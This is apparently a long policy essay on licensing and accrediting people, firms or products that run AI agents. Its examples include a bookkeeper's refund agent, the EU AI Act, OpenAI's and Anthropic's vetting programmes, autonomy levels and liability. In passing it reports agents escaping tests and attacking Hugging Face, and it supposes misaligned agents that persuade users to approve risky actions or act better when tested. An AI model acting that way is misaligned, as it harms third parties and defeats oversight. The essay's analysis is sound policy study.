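The EU's AI Act has the broadest duties for organisations that use AI without building it. It calls them deployers and leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The duties in Articles 4 and 26 overlap with much of what an accreditor would examine, but they do not amount to accreditation because a deployer doesn't need approval before it starts.

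Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. The requirement for authority is especially useful, because a bookkeeper who notices that an agent is paying the wrong people can't do much if only the office manager is allowed to stop it and is away.

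But Article 26 would probably not apply to the refund agent, because the high-risk category has the same gap that weakens the AI driver's licence. In their survey of common uses, Nannini and colleagues class agents that process refunds or pay invoices as high-risk only if the work extends to decisions about matters such as creditworthiness.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, affected both articles. It postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as a change for users of AI systems as well as developers.

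The Omnibus weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, instead of postponing it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints both versions. Deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who ran AI for them. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

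The duty is still compulsory. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an "obligation of means", which requires a firm to make an effort but not to achieve a result. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that a stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. The new wording removes the part of the law most like a competence test, so a firm that sent its bookkeeper on a suitable short course would probably comply even if she learned nothing.

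### Driverless vehicles and drones

Lawmakers in two areas of transport have responded to automation by moving the licence from a person to an organisation.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. A company, such as the manufacturer, takes responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Some vehicles will still need a person on board who is fit and qualified to drive and can take over, but that person will not be liable for how the vehicle drives itself. On journeys without such a person, the passengers need no licence, and a licensed organisation, called a "no-user-in-charge operator", must detect and deal with problems such as a breakdown.

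Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the operator licences depend on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, with pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026. The operator licence is therefore too new to have a safety record.

American drone rules are moving in the same direction. Part 107 requires a person who flies a small drone commercially to pass a written test and hold a remote pilot certificate. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the sight of the people in charge and mostly steer themselves. The organisation operating them would hold the permission. It would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would watch the flights and step in when necessary. None of them would need a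 pilot's certificate, but the organisation would have to train them.

In 2025, the FAA proposed two levels of permission. A permit would cover less risky work, such as deliveries by a company with no more than 100 active drones. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which would require a formal system for managing safety. The final rule may differ.

Both schemes show that a government can license an organisation and hold it responsible for its staff, but they provide weaker support for accrediting organisations that run agents, for two reasons. First, a driving test mainly checks a skill that the self-driving vehicle takes over, whereas someone still has to instruct an AI agent and can do it badly. Second, both schemes also include checks on the machine. The British government must authorise the vehicle, and the FAA would require drone manufacturers to declare that their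 aircraft meet accepted standards. The operator can leave the steering to the machine partly because of those checks, so the precedents support accreditation combined with product approval more strongly than accreditation alone.

### Paperwork and small firms

The main objection is that an accreditor would end up certifying documents, which large firms would find easiest to produce. Saparning makes the first point about existing ISO standards. He argues that a firm can be certified for following the right procedures and still deploy a system that is unsafe in a particular setting. He adds that the companies selling AI systems typically commission the audits, and that auditors use different methods.

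Accreditors can partly answer this by testing firms as well as reading their files. They could send an email with hidden instructions to a copy of the agent, ask the bookkeeper to stop it, and ask the office manager to restore the merged records from the log. A ten-person firm might do as well as a bank, since it has fewer agents to keep track of. But staff can rehearse for an inspection and then go back to their old habits.

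If firms pay the bodies that certify them, those bodies would have the same reason to be lenient as competing exam issuers. The U.S. Senate draft would bar any body that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform. This would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a body with 50 paying customers would still want to keep them all.

The cost to small firms is a harder problem. If accreditation cost £5,000 a year (an invented figure), the ten-person firm would pay £500 per person and a firm of 5,000 would pay £1 per person. Larger firms are not necessarily safer, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed.

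Supporters can reply that duties should depend on what an agent has permission to do. A simple version might look like this:

| What the agent can do | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Read and summarise documents | Nothing |
| Change records that the firm can restore | Name a responsible person and keep logs |
| Spend up to a fixed daily limit | Also rehearse the stop procedure and report incidents |
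| Spend without a fixed limit, or change other organisations' records | Obtain full accreditation, with inspections |

Under this scheme the ten-person firm could avoid an inspection by limiting the agent to £500 of refunds a day. If the agent went wrong, the firm would lose at most £500 a day. Most small firms would probably accept such a limit to avoid the expense of an inspection, and the limit would prevent large losses even if nobody ever inspected the firms.

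The EU also wants duties to be proportionate, but its regulation bases much of the relief from them on company size. An agent's permissions are a better measure, because a firm of ten with an unrestricted agent can do more damage than a firm of 5,000 whose agents can only read data. Similarly, a British firm that carries only its own goods can hold a restricted haulage licence without a professionally qualified transport manager, while a firm that carries other people's goods needs such a manager. A haulier can also use an outside manager, who may serve up to four operators. Small firms could share a qualified person for their agents in the same way, although someone who visits once a month can't stop an agent that goes wrong between visits.

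Scaling has weaknesses of its own. A firm could split £5,000 of spending between ten agents with limits of £500 each, so the rules would have to cover the combined permissions of all its agents. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read confidential files and send emails can leak the files, even if it can't spend any money. Somebody also has to enforce the limits. Banks are well placed to cap payments, provided they can tell which ones come from an agent.

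Accreditation would also miss people who run agents at home. Someone who gives an agent access to their personal email account and bank card has no employer to set limits, and often only the company that supplies the agent can check on them.

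## The case for letting AI companies vet their own users

An AI company can monitor even agents that people run at home, as long as the model runs on the company's servers, because the agent contacts those servers every time it decides what to do next. The company can notice a suspicious pattern, refuse the next request and change its rules within days. Supporters of private vetting therefore want AI companies to decide who gets the riskiest capabilities. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes how Anthropic spotted a pattern and cut the researchers off even though they had hidden their location and purpose.

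Companies do most of this vetting through trusted access programmes, which give approved users capabilities that ordinary accounts lack. The programmes mainly cover cybersecurity and biology, where the same request can be helpful or harmful depending on who makes it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from someone planning a break-in. A company that treats all users the same can't keep this help from criminals without also denying it to the people defending against them.

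The fullest argument for vetting is in OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as the model, so access should grow with evidence that the user is trustworthy. It did not think anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective checks that software could increasingly carry out. But OpenAI still writes the criteria for its own models, so the decision is more centralized than that suggests.

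### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. People who proved their identity got fewer refusals, and a smaller group of invited security teams could request more permissive models. In April OpenAI added further tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can analyse software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. The programme is now part of Daybreak, which OpenAI introduced in May and split into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August.

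Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Willison (2026) noted in April that a contractor called Persona processes photos of applicants' identity documents.

Organisations can apply for either tier. They describe the security work they want to do, and Persona checks that the business is genuine. OpenAI then decides whether the business is suitable, as its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains. Red also requires a single company-controlled login for all users. The most advanced specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval.

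The two tiers, Blue and Red, unlock very different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while the specialised model in Red completed 95.0%. Blue instead helps with less dangerous work, such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works. OpenAI keeps the advanced requests for organisations, which have more to lose than an individual with a new account.

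Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers, although OpenAI has a separate programme for partners who want to do that. Approval takes effect only once an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular staff or projects.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that "thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak by September 2026. The figure excludes rejected applicants, so it doesn't show how selective OpenAI is.

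### Anthropic's restricted models and identity checks

Anthropic started by restricting access to its strongest models. It gave Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, to partners in Project Glasswing, and later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time. Although the company could see what its users were doing, it didn't know who all of them were. Two weeks later the government allowed limited access to Mythos 5. Park (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI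 for 100+ US Orgs* that more than 100 organisations were cleared and that their non-American staff could use the model too.

Anthropic now offers the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards, and vetted users can apply for Mythos, which has weaker ones in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Security workers apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026:

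| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

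Every applicant proves their identity and describes their work. Organisations also declare that they have certain security controls. For the upper two tiers, these include background checks on staff. A company's own red team (employees who attack its systems to find weaknesses) must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certificates, published work or a past test report. Anthropic reviews top-tier applications with the US government.

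Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally records what approved users do so it can look for misuse. It has apparently not published how many users it has admitted to this programme. On 30 November it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

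Other identity checks affect people who never applied for anything. Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's consumer privacy policy has covered the data it collects when it asks users to confirm their age or identity, according to the company's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that a spokesperson said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for possible violations. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* describes the requirement as part of an improved appeals process. An honest user might welcome a way to clear their name, but they have to hand over a selfie and a passport or driving licence to use it.

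### Google and biology

Google's equivalent, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, is for organisations. The company looks into applicants' security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may give access only to their own security teams and must track each employee's use. When Google restricted an earlier cybersecurity model in July 2026, it had published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

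In biology, OpenAI restricts access to its GPT-Rosalind models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes one tier for everyday scientific work and another, with a further review, for frontier research. On its application page, *Request access*, OpenAI asks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety. This comes close to OpenAI accrediting the organisations that apply.

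Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists, which it developed with the US government. It had enrolled its first participants by September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Professional biologists had good reason to want such a programme. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research because it passed questions about subjects such as virology and toxicology to another model.

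### What the companies test

All of these programmes check who applicants are and what they want to do, and most also check how well applicants protect their accounts. Anthropic comes closest to testing competence, because it requires a small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof to have at least two testers with professional certificates. But those certificates show that someone can break into a computer system, which is a different skill from supervising an agent that does so.

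None of the published requirements tests that second skill. OpenAI recommends that Daybreak users isolate their agents from live systems, monitor what the agents do and specify which systems they may touch. It also "strongly" encourages users to switch on a mode in which software reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. New organisations should name the person who will run the first task and the person who will review it. They also do a trial run, but its purpose is to confirm that their access works.

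This gap matters because approved users get agents with fewer safeguards. OpenAI says such models carry extra risks from misalignment (a model pursuing something its user didn't intend) as well as misuse. If an approved tester told an agent to attack a copy of a hospital's network and the agent found a connection to the real one, knowing the tester's name would help afterwards but wouldn't stop the agent from attacking it.

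The licence effect of these programmes on accidents is therefore probably close to zero, apart from any losses that stronger account security prevents. Their coverage is also small. The bookkeeper's refund agent does nothing related to hacking or biology, so nobody at the ten-person firm would need approval.

AI companies could try out a practical exam and check it against later results more easily than a regulator could, because they already have accounts, customers and, in many cases, logs of what agents did.

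### Objections and the companies' replies

A rejected or banned user has no independent body to appeal to. Anthropic can withdraw access to its cybersecurity programme at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and its own safeguards team handles appeals against account bans, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Companies can, however, reconsider their decisions faster than any court could. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to the cybersecurity programme try again after seven days, and AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. But speed is little help to someone the company keeps rejecting, who cannot challenge the decision elsewhere.

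People banned by one company can also try another. Companies could prevent this by sharing a blacklist, but then one company's mistake could exclude somebody from every leading model. The programmes' published rules don't mention such a list. Anthropic also promises to share users' identity data only with its fraud-prevention contractors unless the law requires disclosure, which seems to rule out passing names to a rival.

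Using contractors has also caused trouble. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports complaints about Persona, which had just drawn controversy over its work for the chat platform Discord. Anthropic replies that Persona encrypts the data and may use it only for verification and preventing fraud. Anthropic also says it doesn't train models on the images or copy them to its own systems, although its staff can view them when reviewing an appeal. These limits are reasonable, but a leak would still be serious because people can't change their face as they would a stolen password. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* also found Anthropic vague about which features trigger a check, so users can't easily avoid one.

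Critics also question the companies' motives. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's vetting to the checks banks make on customers, and asks whether the aim is safety or protection from lawsuits. The motive matters because the two aims can require different checks. A company also loses money when it turns a customer away, and it could be tempted to refuse a competitor. OpenAI says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission to Daybreak, but that doesn't address the concern about competitors.

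Approval is also becoming a selling point. In *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, a security firm presents its acceptance by Anthropic as "an independent read on how we operate". Anthropic is less independent than an outside auditor would be, because it sells its model to the firm.

Finally, a company cannot control anyone else's models. When OpenAI launched its programme, it expected other providers to soon offer similarly capable models, including open-weight ones. "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI," an executive at the security firm ArmorCode told SecurityBrief. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

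OpenAI argues that defenders need a head start. It concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that vetting won't prevent all misuse, but says it reduces the risk when combined with other safeguards. This argument is persuasive while the restricted models are clearly better than the alternatives, but once criminals can get an equally good model elsewhere, vetting mostly delays honest users.

AI companies don't vet themselves the way they vet their customers. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no check on its customers could have prevented the attack.

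### What a public licence would add

A public licence could give applicants published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the company. It could also apply to companies that would rather not vet anyone. If a regulator withdrew someone's licence, every company under its authority would have to refuse them. The law could also punish applicants who lied, whereas a company can do little more than close their accounts or sue them.

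Most of this would help against misuse, but it would reduce accidents only if the licence included a good test of supervising agents, which a government would have to design from scratch. A regulator would probably also take longer than two days to approve a security worker during an attack. Public control wouldn't guarantee careful decisions either, since a government order in June led Anthropic to cut off all users of two models.

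Government licensing and company vetting could work together. Banks check their own customers, but the law sets minimum standards and regulators inspect the results. Governments could likewise set minimum checks for the most dangerous AI capabilities and hear appeals, while AI companies handle applications and watch for misuse. The companies would have to do this monitoring under almost any licence, because they are the ones who can see what the agents are doing.

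## The case for approving the agent instead of the person

Supporters of product approval would have a regulator test each AI agent design before it went on sale. Anyone could then run an approved agent, just as anyone can use a microwave oven without a licence.

Their argument has four steps:

1. The more an agent decides for itself, the fewer decisions its operator makes.
2. An operator's skill can prevent harm only through the decisions the operator makes.
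3. As agents become more autonomous, better operators can therefore prevent less of the harm.
4. Safety must then come from the agent's design, so regulators should approve the design.

If this is right, an exam for operators would address a shrinking part of the problem. Product approval could reduce accidents even when a better operator could not have prevented them. For example, a built-in limit on refunds caps the loss no matter who or what made the mistake. Product approval could also protect people who run agents at home, whom accreditation would miss.

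### Five levels of autonomy

A scale for how much an agent decides helps test the argument. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role. The last column below applies these levels to the ten-person firm.

| Level | User's role | What the user still controls | The refund backlog at this level |
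|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The whole plan; the agent acts only when the user asks or agrees | The bookkeeper handles each refund and asks the agent to look up the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Can edit the plan, divide up the work and take over at any time | The agent does the simple refunds and she does the disputed ones |
| 3 | Consultant | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over | The agent plans the job and asks her how to treat matching surnames |
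| 4 | Approver | Chooses which actions need approval, and helps when the agent gets stuck | The agent asks her only about refunds above £200 |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everyone and she can only watch or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues call only the level 1 user an "operator". By the wider definition given earlier, the firm is the operator at every level.

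The levels measure how much an agent involves its user, not how much it can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs in the background without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool. It is very autonomous and nearly harmless. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback is less autonomous but could do far more damage. A developer can also keep a very capable agent at a low level by making it consult the user before every action.

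A regulator could therefore cap the level for each kind of permission, for example by forbidding level 5 for any agent that can make payments. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in a sealed test environment and for work so complicated that a person who stepped in would make the result worse.

Such a rule would need to specify that the user is human. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent could get all its approvals from a second agent with no person watching either.

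### Fewer decisions, but bigger ones

The first step of the argument is true of decisions made during a task. A bookkeeper makes hundreds of them at level 1 and almost none at level 5. But even at level 5, somebody at the firm still chooses the task, connects the accounts and decides whether to stop the agent. Those were the decisions that went wrong in the botched refunds.

The decisions left to the person also become more important as the agent does more. Suppose a bookkeeper has a backlog of 300 refunds and gets 1% of her decisions wrong. If she decides each refund herself, she will make about 3 mistakes. If she gives one instruction that covers all 300, there is a 1% chance that she gets them all wrong, which is still 3 mistakes on average. Her skill matters just as much in the second case, even though she makes far fewer decisions, and when she fails the firm suffers one large loss instead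 of a few small ones.

The second step is nearly true by definition, as long as the decisions include those made before the agent starts and the decision to leave it running. The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because a few large decisions can matter as much as many small ones. More reliable agents could even raise the operator share, because they make fewer mistakes of their own.

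The argument is more convincing about supervision. Feng and colleagues worry that users at level 4 will stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent proposes. They add that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. A course could warn the bookkeeper about this, but she would still face 300 requests on a busy morning. An agent that asked her about only the dozen largest or strangest refunds would probably get more careful answers, and the company that packages the agent is in the best position to build it that way.

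However, the fourth step assumes that a regulator can recognise a bad design in advance. Agents often cause harm in situations unlike those in their training, as Kolt noted, and the regulator's testers may not think of those situations either. An approval test might therefore miss an accident that operators could not prevent either.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would apply to one combination of model, instructions and tools in one operating environment. The agent would carry it as a digital document that other agents and developers could read.

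The developer, not the user, would apply for a certificate. It would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. That body would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the results matched the evidence. If they didn't, the developer could revise the agent or the case and try again.

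Feng and colleagues suggest first testing an agent without any help from a user. An agent that reaches the required success rate alone counts as level 5. If it fails, a person or another AI system gives it approvals, then advice, then more active help in each later round until it succeeds. The amount of help it needs determines its level.

This method could misjudge an unreliable agent that rarely asks for help. The agent would need a lot of help to pass, which suggests a low level, but a customer's copy might carry on alone and make mistakes. To show that an agent will stay below a certain level, testers would also have to tempt it to act without permission and see whether it does.

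A certificate of this kind records how much an agent involves its user. It doesn't cover the agent's safety, which Feng and colleagues treat as a separate case, though a developer could prepare both together. An agent that consulted the bookkeeper as required and then paid the wrong customer would still meet the terms of a level 3 certificate.

The renewal rule causes the most difficulty. Any change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, perhaps more quickly if the change was minor. But at the ten-person firm, the office manager connected the database and the payment account. She could have invalidated the certificate without knowing it existed, and the developer might never find out.

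A testing body also could not approve every set-up in advance. An agent with 20 optional connections has 2²⁰ possible set-ups, or just over a million. So the certificate would have to cover a range of permissions, and the agent would have to block any set-up outside that range.

### Driving tests for machines

A less technical idea is to make the machine take something like a driving test. *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015) reported that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan wanted self-driving cars to pass a licensing test, partly because differences in manufacturers' sensors, maps and software make some cars better drivers than others. The same reasoning applies to agents, because agents built on different models misbehave at different rates.

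Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues revived the idea in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (*Science Robotics*, 2026). They argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may do more than technical checklists to build trust in autonomous systems. That is plausible, because most people know what passing a driving test involves and few could interpret a safety audit. But a familiar test could win trust without predicting accidents, and a regulator should care more about preventing accidents than about winning trust.

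TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* invited companies to earn an "Autonomous Driver Licence" for their systems on country roads, motorways and city streets around a 2025 trade fair in Munich. The testing firm DEKRA was to check the systems first. The scheme was partly for publicity, and TUM's *IAA ADL Slidedeck* (2025) described the handover of the licence as "symbolic" and "PR-accompanied".

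Germany's legal procedure for self-driving vehicles is a better model. According to All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions*, a vehicle that can drive itself within a defined area first needs a technical inspection and type approval. The authorities must then approve the area, and independent experts assess how the vehicle handles real traffic there. A regulator could also approve agents in two stages, first the product and then a particular use, such as paying refunds up to a fixed limit from one firm's account. The second stage would catch some of the bad permissions that a general test would miss, but it would also bring back much of the cost of inspecting each firm.

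An agent can take a test thousands of times, far more than a person can. If it completes *n* independent trials without a serious failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule works because an agent with a failure rate of 3/*n* would have only about a 5% chance of passing all *n* trials. So 3,000 trials without a serious failure would give about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. One pass would also cover every identical copy of the agent, whereas a driving licence covers one person.

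But a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough. If customers ran the agent a million times a day, that rate would mean up to 1,000 serious failures daily. The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble real work and the agent behaves the same way in both. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An agent that can tell it is being tested could likewise behave better in tests than at work, even if nobody programmed it to.

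The pass mark also matters, because an easy test would keep out only the worst products. Fortune (2024) reported that Henry Liu, who proposed a basic driving test for robot vehicles, expected any company ready for large-scale deployment to pass it easily. He also acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash.

### A licence that belongs to the agent

In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, the writer Sinead Bovell proposes a licensing scheme that sounds like product approval but works quite differently. It would cover agents that spend money, sign contracts or move financial assets, but not those that fill in forms or help find bugs in code. A body modelled on Visa would issue the licences.

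To get a licence for an agent, a person would prove their identity, as they do when opening a bank account. The agent could then buy a plane ticket for them, and the airline would have to check that the agent's licence was valid. The owner would be responsible for an ordinary mistake, such as a ticket for the wrong flight. The licensing body could revoke the licence for fraud. If someone hacked the agent, the licensing body would shut it down and handle the loss. A company could cover all its agents with a corporate licence instead of getting one for each.

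Although the licence belongs to the agent, the check is on its owner. Bovell doesn't describe any test of how the agent behaves or how well the owner can run it. Her scheme is mostly the equivalent of car registration, with a power to withdraw it. It would therefore help more with the bookkeeper's invented refunds than with the botched ones.

Bovell's best idea is to have the other party to a transaction check the licence. An airline or a bank can turn away an unlicensed agent even if the agent's developer has never heard of the scheme. But this wouldn't help with harm inside a firm, such as when an agent merges customer records, because no outside business is involved to check the licence. Bovell would also exempt agents that review CVs, a use the EU treats as high-risk. She is mainly concerned with who pays when a transaction goes wrong, and that doesn't cover rejected job applicants.

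### What Congress has proposed

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the development of the most capable AI models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later proposed a licensing body. The three main federal proposals of late 2026 also focus on developers and models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

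| Proposal | Main control | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer can release an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government safety standards and a power to block release | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

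Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, comes closest to product approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for models, which would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The FRONTIER Act shows how little these proposals would apply to ordinary operators. Its forerunner, a draft published in June, would not have applied to most companies that use AI in their daily work, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that the draft largely left the regulation of AI deployment to the states. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July version, said it focused on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

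The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It aims to prevent catastrophes that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It requires a developer to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year if the developer and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The licence it creates is for the organisations that assess the largest developers.

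The July FRONTIER text even uses "deploy" differently from the EU's AI Act. In the FRONTIER text, deploying a model means making it available to somebody else, so the ten-person firm would not be deploying anything when it set its agent to work.

None of the three proposals appears to put a duty on a person or firm merely for running a finished agent, but they do cover developers that run agents themselves. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, and it would let a federal standards centre require human oversight of AI development. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs justified the bill partly by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". That describes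 the attack on Hugging Face, in which the developer was also the operator.

The proposals also leave a gap in product approval, because they focus on the model. The July FRONTIER text would impose no requirements on the company that packaged the refund agent unless that company had also trained a frontier model. A regulator could approve the underlying model as safe and never see the default setting that let the agent pay refunds without anyone's approval. The SAFE AI Act might influence such settings indirectly. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a reason to be strict with the companies that build on their models. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

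### Why aircraft have pilots

Supporters of operator licences reply that an operator can still give a well-designed agent the wrong permissions. The manufacturer of a microwave can stop it from running with the door open, because nobody needs it to do that. An agent's developer can't block write access to customer databases, because many firms need it, and the agent may have no way to detect that many of a particular firm's customers share a surname.

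They can also point to aviation, where governments both approve the aircraft's design and license the pilot. The approval comes with a flight manual that sets limits on things like weight and speed, and the pilot must stay within them because even an approved aircraft can crash if it is overloaded.

Aviation shows that approving the machine and licensing the person can work together, but it doesn't show that AI agents need both. A pilot has to use judgement throughout a flight. Where a machine takes over that work, regulators have started to stop requiring individual licences, as Britain has for passengers in some driverless vehicles.

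A regulator could decide this separately for each agent, by listing the conditions for approving it and checking which ones software can enforce. For the refund agent, software could enforce a daily limit, a ban on merging records that share only a surname, and a pause when refunds suddenly increase. The bookkeeper would then need to know little more than how to describe the task and where to find the off-switch, which a page of instructions could cover. The operator of an agent that chose suppliers and negotiated contracts would need to know much more, including what the firm can afford and which promises it can keep.

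## The case against any licence: liability, existing law and the cost of barriers

Opponents of licensing want the law to act after harm instead of before it. Anyone could run an agent, but they would have to pay for any damage it did, and existing law would still punish fraud and hacking. They also argue that the burden of a licence on honest users would outweigh the accidents it prevented, and that nobody should need the state's permission to use a computer.

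### When liability works better than regulation

Someone who expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator tells them how. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide whether this incentive will work better than regulation. It works better when:

1. The people taking the risk know more about it than the authorities do.
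2. They can pay in full for any harm they cause.
3. They are likely to face a lawsuit if they cause harm.
4. Liability costs less to administer than regulation.

An example shows why the second and third matter. Suppose the ten-person firm could spend £2,000 on better controls for its agent, which would cut the chance of a £100,000 loss to its customers by five percentage points. The controls would prevent £5,000 of expected harm, so they are worth buying. If the firm is certain to pay for the whole loss, it will buy them. But if customers would win compensation only 30% of the time, the controls would save the firm only £1,500, which is less than they cost, so it won't buy them.

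Courts could in theory correct this by raising damages to £333,000, so that the firm again expects to pay £100,000 on average, but this works only if the firm has £333,000 to pay.

The fourth consideration usually favours liability. A regulator has to check everyone, while a court examines a person's precautions only after something has gone wrong. Shavell builds his case on this difference in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). If a million people run agents and 1,000 of them cause an accident each year, examiners would have to assess a million candidates, while courts would hear at most 1,000 cases a year.

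### A firm and an anonymous hobbyist

Now compare the ten-person firm with a hobbyist who runs an agent at home under a false name.

| | Ten-person firm | Anonymous hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Knows its accounts and customers better than any regulator could | Knows the set-up, but perhaps not whom it could harm |
| Ability to pay | Enough for botched refunds, but not for a large data leak | Little more than personal savings |
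| Chance of a lawsuit | Fairly high for large losses, because customers know whom to sue | Very low, unless someone traces the agent |
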